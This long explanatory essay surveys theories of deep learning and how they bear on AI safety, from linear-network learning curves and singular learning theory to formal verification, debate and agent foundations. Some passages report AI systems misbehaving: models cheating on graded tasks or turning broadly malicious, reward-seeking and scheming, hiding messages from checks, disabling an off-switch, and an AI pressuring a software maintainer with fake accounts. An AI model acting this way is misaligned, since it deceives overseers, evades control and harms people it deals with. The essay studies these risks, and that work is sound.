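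The smallest example has two parameters, a and b, and computes f(x) = bax. Suppose the right answer is always sx, and the inputs have an average square of 1. The loss is then ½(s − ab)². If the training steps are very small, the parameters change at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

The solution takes three steps:

1. Both a² and b² grow at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so the difference between them never changes. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal.
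2. Write u for the product ab, which is how much of the pattern the network has learned. Then du/dt = 2u(s − u). Learning is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because little remains to learn.
3. The solution is an S-shaped curve, u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)), where u₀ is the starting value.

In 2014 Andrew Saxe and others showed that a larger linear network can behave like many copies of this one. Under the right starting conditions, the network learns each pattern in the data along a separate S-shaped curve, and s measures the pattern's strength. Suppose the data contain one pattern of strength 4 and another of strength 1, and that u starts at 0.001 for both. At time 2 the network has learned almost all of the strong pattern and 5% of the weak one. By time 5 it has learned 96% of the weak one. The loss drops from 8.5 to about 0.45, barely moves for a while, and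 then drops again.

A theorist who knew the weak pattern's strength could have calculated from the start that the network would be halfway to learning it at time 3.45, though someone watching might well call it an emergent ability. The solution also explains why learning happens in stages. The stages come from depth, since a single-layer network would have learned both patterns at the same pace.

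The calculation requires inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, carefully chosen starting values, and no nonlinear operations. Language models meet none of these conditions. Ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones, which suggests that the solved model is partly right about them. But nobody knows how to measure the strength of an ability, such as writing working software, in a collection of web pages, so nobody can put it into the formula.

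### What happens at infinite width

Physicists derive the ideal gas law by assuming an infinite number of particles, and it describes a real container of gas very well. Theorists of deep learning similarly let the number of units in each layer go to infinity, so they can describe the whole population of units and ignore what each one does.

They have found two such limits, which differ in how quickly the network's output is scaled down as the width n grows. If the output is scaled by 1/√n, each parameter hardly moves during training, though the tiny movements add up to a large change in the output. Theorists can accurately predict the performance of a network in this "lazy" regime, but the network never changes its internal features. If the output is scaled by 1/n, the parameters have to move further to have the same effect, and the network develops new features. This is the "rich" regime,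 and it led to the μP rules for copying hyperparameters from narrow models to wide ones.

The difference also appears in finite networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its units grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's units. The units barely moved when they multiplied the output by 30, but the loss still fell, so a falling loss wasn't enough to tell whether the network had discovered the structure behind its data.

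There is some evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to the lazy regime. If so, much alignment training would mostly recombine features the model learned in pretraining and add few new ones.

Many theorists believe that practical networks are rough approximations to infinitely large ones, just as a weather forecast computed on a grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. It implies that a network's finite size usually makes it perform worse but saves data, memory and computation. Researchers could refute the hypothesis by finding a general benefit of finite size that they cannot get in any other way. Nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it.

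If the hypothesis is true, a larger network is like a finer grid, and results should converge as networks grow. Theorists still need to know which limit a network is approaching. If the width becomes infinite while the dataset stays fixed, the network can fit every example perfectly, and the usual scaling with model size disappears. To study scaling laws, theorists have to let data and parameters grow together. Depth also has two competing limits, which lead to different solutions in Transformers, and it isn't clear which is more important.

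In the grid analogy, a finer grid gives a better solution to the same equation. But developers make models more capable partly by changing the equation, for example by adding months of reinforcement learning on new kinds of task. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect results to carry over from one equation to another.

### A law that came before its explanation

The best case so far of theory explaining where a trend stops concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. In one dimension, a loss with sharpness S is ½Sθ². A training step with learning rate η turns θ into

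θ − ηSθ = (1 − ηS)θ

θ shrinks towards the minimum if the sharpness S is below 2/η, but above that boundary each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the boundary is 20. At a sharpness of 21, each step multiplies the error by −1.1, so after 50 steps the error is 117 times as large. On this reasoning, training should fail as soon as the sharpness passes 2/η.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and others trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, using the whole dataset for every step. The sharpness rose steadily at first, then levelled off at about 2/η for every learning rate η they tried, while the loss went on falling. They called this regime the edge of stability. Someone who fitted a curve to the early rise would have predicted that the sharpness would keep rising or that training would break down.

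The explanation, which came later, depends on the sharpness of a real loss varying from place to place, unlike a perfect parabola's. In a simple model, the loss is ½S(y)x², where x is the unstable direction and the sharpness S changes along another direction, y. The slope of the loss in the y direction is ½S′(y)x², so each training step also moves y towards lower sharpness, by an amount proportional to x². When the sharpness rises too far, x swings more widely, which pushes the network into a flatter region, and the oscillation dies down. Alex Damian and others turned this idea into a general quantitative account in 2022, and later work used it to predict the parameters' path closely.

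The account explains why sharpness stops rising at 2/η, and it implies that halving the learning rate doubles that level. But theorists have proved the initial rise in sharpness only for deep linear networks, and the most accurate predictions are for training on the whole dataset at every step, whereas developers of language models use small batches.

### Is deep learning too complicated for theory?

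Simon and colleagues argue that a system with billions of interacting parameters could still have a simple theory. Physicists and biologists have to infer the rules of the systems they study, whereas AI researchers wrote the training rule themselves and can record every number it produces. Complicated systems can also have simple overall behaviour. Nobody can calculate the path of every particle of water in a turbulent flow, but engineers can predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent from a single figure, the Reynolds number, which combines the pipe's width with the water's speed, density and viscosity.

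This is a good answer for the architecture and the training rule, but a weaker one for the data. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet found a simple description of real datasets.

Older theory had a poor record. It gave guarantees for simple models, but neural networks perform much better than those guarantees suggest. Simon and colleagues think newer theory will do better because it aims to predict what typically happens, and researchers check its predictions against experiments.

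Others doubt that theory matters, since engineers have built extraordinary systems without it. Simon and colleagues reply that engineers built the steam engine and the aeroplane before they had a theory of either, but that theory then helped them build better ones. LeCun used the same two examples to argue that invention comes first. Simon and colleagues add that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly.

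Both sides can be right about the history, but the timing of a theory also matters. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics 112 years later, in 1824. A theory of deep learning that arrived a century late could not help the people who had to decide whether to trust the first dangerous systems.

### What averages leave out

Even with a mature learning mechanics, we might not be able to answer the questions that matter most for safety. Simon and colleagues favour accurate predictions of typical behaviour over guarantees about the worst case. They also accept that the theory will leave out a lot, because a theory that included every detail would be as complex as the systems it describes.

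A model's average loss can look normal even if the model occasionally does something terrible. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 and does something terrible in one conversation in a million, and that those conversations have a loss 10 points above the average. They raise the average by 0.00001. The best scaling-law forecasts are off by about 0.2%, which is 0.004 here, or 400 times that increase. If the model held 100 million conversations a day, it would do the terrible thing 100 times a day.

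Tests of behaviour have a related weakness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that developers can't put a model into every possible situation, so they rely on proxies and have to ask how well these generalise. Surprisingly, in one comparison it reports, models that often reason about what a test is checking respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in use. That relationship is useful, but it is another fitted trend, and no theory predicts whether it will hold for the next generation of models.

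Researchers can't yet predict even which way a model will generalise from its training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two cases. In 2025 Owain Evans and others trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in general, recommending theft and praising Hitler. In August 2026 Richard Qi and others at Anthropic studied a version of Claude Opus that the company had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating. It cheated on all sorts of graded tasks, but it refused to help with terrorism or to go rogue, just as the ordinary model did. It did these things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

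Both models learned to behave badly in training. In one, the bad behavior spread to everything the model did, while in the other it stayed confined to graded tasks. Researchers have since suggested reasons for this difference, but a theory that could justify extrapolation would have predicted it.

### Why equal scores can hide different solutions

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reason is the networks' internal structure. Two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and they may then behave differently on anything new. Fine-tuning, human feedback and most other alignment methods change what a model is trained on or rewarded for, so they affect its internal structure only indirectly, and the training data may not determine that structure.

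Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory to explain which structure a network ends up with. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory over more than two decades. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures the complexity of a solution. Around each solution is a region of parameter settings whose loss is within some small margin of the solution's own. Halving that margin halves the region's volume if λ is 1, but cuts it by a factor of about 1,000 if λ is 10. A simple solution, with a low λ, sits in a broad basin that is easier to find.

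Most of the theory's results are about Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters and updates it as data arrive. Let U be a simple solution and V a more complex one with a lower loss. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of U is roughly

n(ℓ_V − ℓ_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) log n

where ℓ is the loss of each solution. The first term favours the accurate solution and grows in proportion to n. The second favours the simple one and grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose that U's loss is 0.001 higher and its λ is 10 lower. The simple solution wins until there are about 117,000 examples, and after that the accurate one does. If V is the behaviour developers want and U is a crude substitute, a network could settle on the substitute even though the data favour the real thing.

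More data would solve that problem, but not a harder version in which the two solutions behave identically on all the training data and differ only in situations the data doesn't include. Their losses are then equal, so the first term is zero and the odds in favour of the simple solution are about n¹⁰. Adding more data of the same kind strengthens the preference for the simple solution. This is a clear case where theory predicts that an approach will not start working at larger scale.

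It is uncertain how far the warning applies to real systems, because developers train networks by gradient descent, which does not necessarily end up where Bayesian learning would. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the resemblance between the two as a hypothesis, but experimenters have found the theory a useful guide. In small Transformers, for example, they have watched structure develop in stages, first for pairs of adjacent words, then for longer phrases, and then for nested brackets.

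The theory also doesn't imply that the bad solution is the simple one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that it will be, because human values are complicated and a cruder substitute would fit many datasets. Harms's hope for corrigible AI rests on the possibility that willingness to accept correction is simpler than human values as a whole. If it were also simpler in Watanabe's sense, the same bias toward simple solutions would help developers. Nobody has measured λ for either aim in a large model.

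Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objections that such a deep understanding may be unnecessary or out of reach. They reply that people should not expect to handle a powerful technology safely with only a shallow, empirical grasp of it. They also point out that a task can be very difficult and still be necessary, though this doesn't make the task easier.

### Which traits does reinforcement learning spread?

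Developers are putting more and more computation into reinforcement learning, which pessimists expect to produce the most dangerous aims. In *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, calls for research into which causes of scheming will weaken with larger training runs and which will strengthen. By the end of 2026, several groups had begun to study this question mathematically.

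Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrowed an equation from evolutionary biology. George Price published it in 1970. It gives the difference between parents and their offspring in a population's average for some trait, such as tail length. For a trait that an observer can recognise in a model's answers, it becomes

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is how common the trait is, s is 1 for an answer that shows it and 0 for one that doesn't, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes those answers 4% more likely and the rest 4% less likely. The covariance is 0.02, and the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 52%. Flattery was not itself rewarded,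 but it spread because it happened to occur in answers that the reward favoured. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

This was tested on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and it was rewarded only for correct answers. The share of hints that were right varied from 10% to 90% between training runs. Models whose hints had been right at least half of the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The covariances, summed over training, closely matched the measured change.

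The match is only weak evidence that the Price equation can predict how training will change a model. The equation is true by definition, and the researchers could calculate ω only by comparing the model before and after each step, so they were explaining changes that had already happened. To forecast a change, they would need to work out ω from the reward and the training data. The equation is also no use for studying traits too rare to appear in a sample. If a model does something in one answer in a million, a sample of 1,000 answers has only a 0.1% chance of including it.

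Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments they have so far made only in words. The team checked it in experiments with several reinforcement learning set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

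Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains this by the intuition that training reinforces a widely useful habit of thought in more circumstances than a narrow one. Imagine 1,000 training steps spread evenly over 10 environments. Only 100 steps can reinforce a skill that works in just one environment, but all 1,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader will reward. With 100 environments, only 10 steps can reinforce the skill, but all 1,000 can still reinforce the habit. *Physics of RL* found a scaling law for this effect in a toy model. Enough variety in training makes reward-seeking win in that model, however unlikely it is at the start, and the boundary where it begins to win is close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

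The same reasoning gives some reason to worry less about scheming. A schemer seeks reward only as a means to some later goal, so it has to do extra reasoning that makes no difference during training. Redwood suggests that this reasoning might fade, leaving a plain reward-seeker. But careful planning and arithmetic are also useful in many environments, so varied training should strengthen them too, and the argument doesn't show which general habit will become strongest.

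Experiments on real models have so far given mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. The researchers used artificial documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and another authority, such as its users, liked something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

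OpenAI has not published enough about o3's training for outsiders to say which difference between the models matters. Both experiments compared models with less and more reinforcement learning, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety. A direct test would train several copies of one model with equal computation and vary only the number of environments.

Other regularities in reinforcement learning still have no explanation. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined how training changes each matrix of parameters. Most of the improvement in reasoning came from the simplest part of the change, a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this reduces nearly 17 million numbers to about 8,000. This part moved in an almost straight line throughout training, in 13 language models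 and under 10 training algorithms. Extending the line from early in a run gave over 96% of the final reasoning performance up to 2.5 times faster. The study measured reasoning, so it is unknown whether a change in a model's aims would follow an equally simple path.

### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability studies what the parts of a trained network do. Simon and colleagues hope it will be to learning mechanics what biology is to physics. Interpretability can supply details that averages leave out, since two networks with the same scores may differ inside. Howe's forecast of induction, for instance, relied on earlier work of this kind.

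One obstacle has been that a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and built tools to separate them. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped popularise that view, now thinks it is mostly wrong. According to a summary of his essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata examined neurons in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that about 90% seemed to have one main function, while only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. He attributes much of the apparent mixing to weak tools and older architectures.

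If this holds for other models, researchers may be able to trace a large network's reasoning neuron by neuron. That would make it easier to distinguish a model with the intended aims from one that merely scores well. Africa calls the most optimistic version of the idea highly speculative. Even with a reliable label for every neuron, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce decisions, including in situations new to the model.

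## Could formal proof or a general theory of agents replace experiment?

Experiments cover only the cases someone tries, and learning mechanics would mostly describe how networks typically behave. A proof can cover every case its assumptions allow, including cases too rare or dangerous to test. Some researchers therefore want proofs that particular AI systems are safe. Others accept weaker mathematical arguments, or look for a theory of agents that would hold whatever the agents are made of.

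### The parts of a guarantee

Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a stated specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using it on advanced AI. The scheme requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

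Suppose an AI controls the heater in a water tank, and the water must never get hotter than 80°C. The world model says that the water warms by 1 to 3 degrees in each minute that the heater is on, and never warms when it is off. Once a minute, a small program called a gatekeeper passes on the AI's command, but it refuses to turn the heater on if the water is above 77°C. The proof is short:

1. If the water is at 77°C or below, a minute of heating takes it to 80°C at most.
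2. If the water is above 77°C, the heater is off and the water gets no hotter.
3. So if the water starts at 80°C or below, it never goes above 80°C.

The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the AI could be a neural network of any size with any aims. Nobody would need to know whether an alignment method that worked on weaker models still worked on it. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise place no conditions on how developers build the AI or whether anyone can interpret it.

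The proof does depend on the figure of 3 degrees a minute, which somebody had to get by measuring heaters or from physics that rests on earlier experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for an imperfect model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the system keeps to its specification for n steps with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand per minute, the guarantee is 94% for an hour but only 24% for a day. The verifier cannot supply ε, so engineers have to estimate it from experience.

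Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the case for theory, but engineers could also learn from the bridges that collapsed.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, while the worst dangers from AI are in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that bugs would not make the program fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or faulty transistors in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the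 risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Many dangers from AI are harder to model than a landing. One proposed use of formal verification is a DNA-making machine that provably cannot make anything harmful. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict the effects of a new virus is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require detailed measurements of it as a starting point. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

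The specification is also hard to write, because people disagree about what counts as harm. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context. Anyone trying to prove that a chatbot never spreads misinformation would have to decide whether such a photograph counts, and predict what readers will do with the chatbot's answers.

Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a world model has to be a sound over-approximation, not an exact description. This means that it must allow for everything that could really happen, and may also allow for much that could not. The model of the water tank, for example, gives a range for the warming and ignores the currents.

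Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, applies this idea to viruses. Researchers could check every protein a virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, modelling only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair of proteins lets the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because a cautious model classifies anything as dangerous unless the danger can be ruled out.

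This is far easier than simulating a body, but it may still be far beyond present science. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and in quantum chemistry as well. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the idea of useful sound over-approximations "risible". Ammann's test also covers only infection, and Dickson points out that a DNA sequence could do harm in other ways, such as if someone inserted it directly into human cells.

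A defender of the proposal replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. The early projects they suggest include machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. Specifications for these are much easier to write. But a list of forbidden pathogens covers only known dangers, so it doesn't address Wentworth's worry that nobody will think to ask the right question.

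Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good world models must be possible, because an AI must be able to predict the world well to carry out complicated and dangerous plans. This is true, but verification is harder because it has to cover every plan the AI might choose, while the AI needs to predict the results of only one.

Ammann would add a monitor that compares the world model with what happens. If the water in the tank warmed by 4 degrees in a minute, the monitor would detect that the model was wrong and switch control to a simpler backup system. The verifier then has to prove only that, over the next few steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is only as good as the model and the monitor checks the model. The commenter who dismissed over-approximations disagreed, and liked monitoring but thought it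 pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. However, a monitor helps only if there is time to recover after it detects the error.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they reach over the internet, is the one that the proof describes. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system. People would then have to trust the hardware that does this, so somebody would still have to inspect it.

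### An AI that might manipulate its users

Ammann intends these methods for AI systems that might be able to manipulate people, copy themselves to other computers or improve themselves, but cannot yet discover new physics. She aims to contain such a system and still get useful work from it, without having to change its goals.

A contained AI could still hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that passes every check. Ammann suggests proving that only one answer meets the specification. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,000 answers are acceptable, its choice can convey about 10 bits, enough for a two-letter message.

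Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work such systems could do if they were used only for tasks with provably unique answers. Ammann had already conceded that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. She thinks it suits electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that people understand scientifically. The approach largely excludes chatbots and general-purpose agents, which have provided most of the evidence about alignment so far.

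### Proving things about a neural network

The proof about the water tank did not have to cover the AI's network because the gatekeeper could overrule it. But sometimes the network's own decisions matter, as when a network advises pilots how to avoid a collision. A verifier then has to analyse the network, usually by calculating upper and lower bounds for each unit in turn.

Suppose we want to prove that the tiny network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, never outputs more than 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so bounding each term separately shows only that y is at most 2. This bound is loose because the two terms cannot both be large. A verifier can tighten it by splitting the problem into two cases. The first term is zero when x is zero or negative, and the second is zero when x is positive. In both cases the remaining term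 is at most 1, so y is at most 1, which proves the claim.

Each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases to check, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers use tighter bounds to avoid checking most of them, but network size still severely limits what they can verify.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes an annual contest in neural network verification. One long-standing test uses 45 networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, that give turning advice to aircraft. The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The benchmark for image Transformers uses models with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because its designers removed most of the usual layers to make verification manageable. A language model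 with a trillion parameters is more than ten million times as large as these Transformers.

The properties to be proved are also much simpler than the ones people care about in a chatbot. For example, a verifier may have to prove that changing every colour value in a picture by up to 1/255 won't change the network's label. One benchmark does involve language, including questions people ask to find out whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small separate network classifies the list. The verifier examines only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, so the proof doesn't cover the language model.

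The verifiers also need testing. One benchmark includes false claims whose counterexamples are hard to find, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong result and earns 10 for a correct one. Many verifiers model exact arithmetic, but computer chips round numbers, so even a proof about software relies on a slightly idealised model of the machine that runs it. This mismatch causes disputes, and in 2026 the organisers introduced separate rules for counterexamples that work only if one allows an error of up to 0.0001.

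Vibecheck came second of the 13 tools in the contest. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which suggests that AI is making verification tools much quicker to build.

### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

AI has also reduced the work of producing proofs. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, dozens of AI agents directed by its staff wrote the new version in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments. When Ammann answered her critics, she illustrated rapid progress with the rise in AI systems' success rate on a standard set of mathematics problems from 26% to 63% in a year.

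Readers can trust a computer-checked proof without reading all of it, because a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. They only need to trust the checker and understand the statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the classification theorem long before AI agents wrote a proof of it, but nobody has an equivalent statement for "this AI is safe".

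Dalrymple and colleagues' examples show how much specifications vary in difficulty. For an AI that translates programs between languages, much of the specification is that the new program must do the same as the old one. For a household robot, the specification includes making sure no harm comes to people. Making proofs easier to produce helps greatly with the translator, but someone still has to define harm for the robot.

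Dickson predicted that AI would help more with proving than with modelling and specification. Ammann agrees that specifications now need the most human attention. Her *Safeguarded AI* (2026) says that as AI systems prove more, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. She hopes that AI can help people write these by suggesting counterexamples and cases they have overlooked. This should help with honest mistakes, but an untrustworthy AI could leave out the most important case.

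That document sets out the revised plan for a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple started the programme, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

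The programme has since changed course twice, both times because AI advanced faster than its directors had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the money to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs. It then dropped the next phase of its work on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Ammann also now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

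The physical projects showed how much work goes into a model. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the medicine supply chain to model it. Software is easier to model because it already consists of symbols, and there are good precedents for verifying it. An earlier American programme put formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, into real vehicles. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

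ARIA still uses experiments alongside formal proof. On the latest funding page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme, ARIA asks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. A separate team will then attack each verified system. These attacks can reveal a false assumption that a proof checker would not detect.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. Secure software would make it harder for a hostile AI to break into other computers, but would do little to stop an AI from misusing access that people had given it. When Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, it was exploiting a person's trust. Ammann also acknowledges that how much AI can help her programme depends on how well aligned the AI is. The programme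 therefore monitors whether alignment methods keep working as AI becomes more capable.

### Estimates and debates

For many questions about AI, a full proof is out of reach and testing gives weak evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car travels a million miles without needing help, it probably fails less than once per million miles. That estimate is optimistic, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of passing the test. Being 95% confident that the rate is lower than that would take about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only while conditions stayed the same. For example, other drivers might become more aggressive once they got used to the car.

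Researchers have developed better ways to estimate the probability of rare failures in language models. But *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing methods don't guarantee accurate estimates, and proposes a way to prove upper limits on that probability instead.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, tries to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure, without running it on large numbers of inputs. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, which has to exclude every exception, a heuristic argument starts from the assumption that two quantities are unrelated and is revised if someone finds a connection.

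For example, suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal signals are both high, and each is high for one input in 10,000. If the signals are unrelated, the model will do it for one input in 100 million. Someone testing a million random inputs would probably never see it. If a researcher then finds that the first signal makes the second high half of the time, the estimate rises to one in 20,000. A heuristic argument can therefore be badly wrong if it misses a single connection.

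ARC's published results concern very small models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried several methods on Transformers with up to four layers. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity did better than random testing. But importance sampling, which tests inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that selection, did better still. In *AlgZoo* (2026), ARC published trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters as unsolved challenges. ARC's approach is a long way from replacing tests of large language models.

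Debate lets a weak judge check the claims of stronger systems. Suppose two AI systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge can't repeat the whole calculation, but can ask both systems for the value halfway through. If they disagree about that value, the judge looks for the mistake in the first half, and otherwise in the second half. After about 20 questions, only one step is left, and the judge can check it. The judge will reach the right answer as long as one debater is honest and calculates correctly.

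Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proved a more general result in *AI safety via debate* (2018), using complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A single AI that presents its evidence to the same judge can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but no one has proved it.

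Real arguments are harder to divide than calculations. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible parts and hide the error so well that even the honest debater can't find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate to deal with this. Their guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in judging the parts don't greatly change the conclusion. Researchers need experiments to find out how often real arguments are stable and whether training produces debaters skilled enough for the theorems to apply.

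Widely held assumptions in complexity theory can also be false. Many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Nobody found an algorithm fast enough to contradict it for about 25 years, until OpenAI's AI found one in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The debate results above do not use the hypothesis, but many proofs that other problems are hard do, and those proofs no longer support their conclusions. People's failure to find a fast algorithm was poor evidence about what a more capable system would find.

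### A theory for any capable agent

Agent foundations is the search for general facts about goals and reasoning. Researchers hope these facts will apply to any capable system, including one that works nothing like a neural network. Much of the early work described an agent as an expected-utility maximiser, which gives each outcome a value and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average value.

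For example, suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to finishing its task and 0 to any other outcome. It will certainly finish unless its operators switch it off, and there is a 10% chance that they will. If it can disable the switch without losing any utility, its expected utility is 10 if it does so and 9 if it leaves the switch alone. It will therefore disable the switch, although nobody gave it a desire to survive. This holds whether the agent is a neural network or a hand-written program. But it applies only to systems that maximise expected utility, and researchers disagree about how well that describes future AI.

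Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that a theory of minds is necessary. With such a theory, researchers could judge whether a simulated chance to seize power puts an AI in the same state as a real chance would. He thinks regulators need one too, because without it they have to choose among a company whose AI rarely says anything offensive, one whose AI failed to deceive its testers, and one whose AI seems submissive.

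Soares sets a high standard for understanding AI. He thinks researchers should be able to write programs by hand that do some of what trained networks do, and predict strange failures before anyone observes them. Several teams should then have competing theories of how AI minds will change as they grow. He regards interpretability research as a foundation for this science, so he is not asking for theory to replace observation.

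He also sees two problems with his own proposal. People trying to understand AI well enough to align it would probably learn how to make it more capable first. Any theory would also still face its first full test when failure could be fatal, because of the gap between before and after. He concludes that people should stop building more capable AI and look for another route to a good future.

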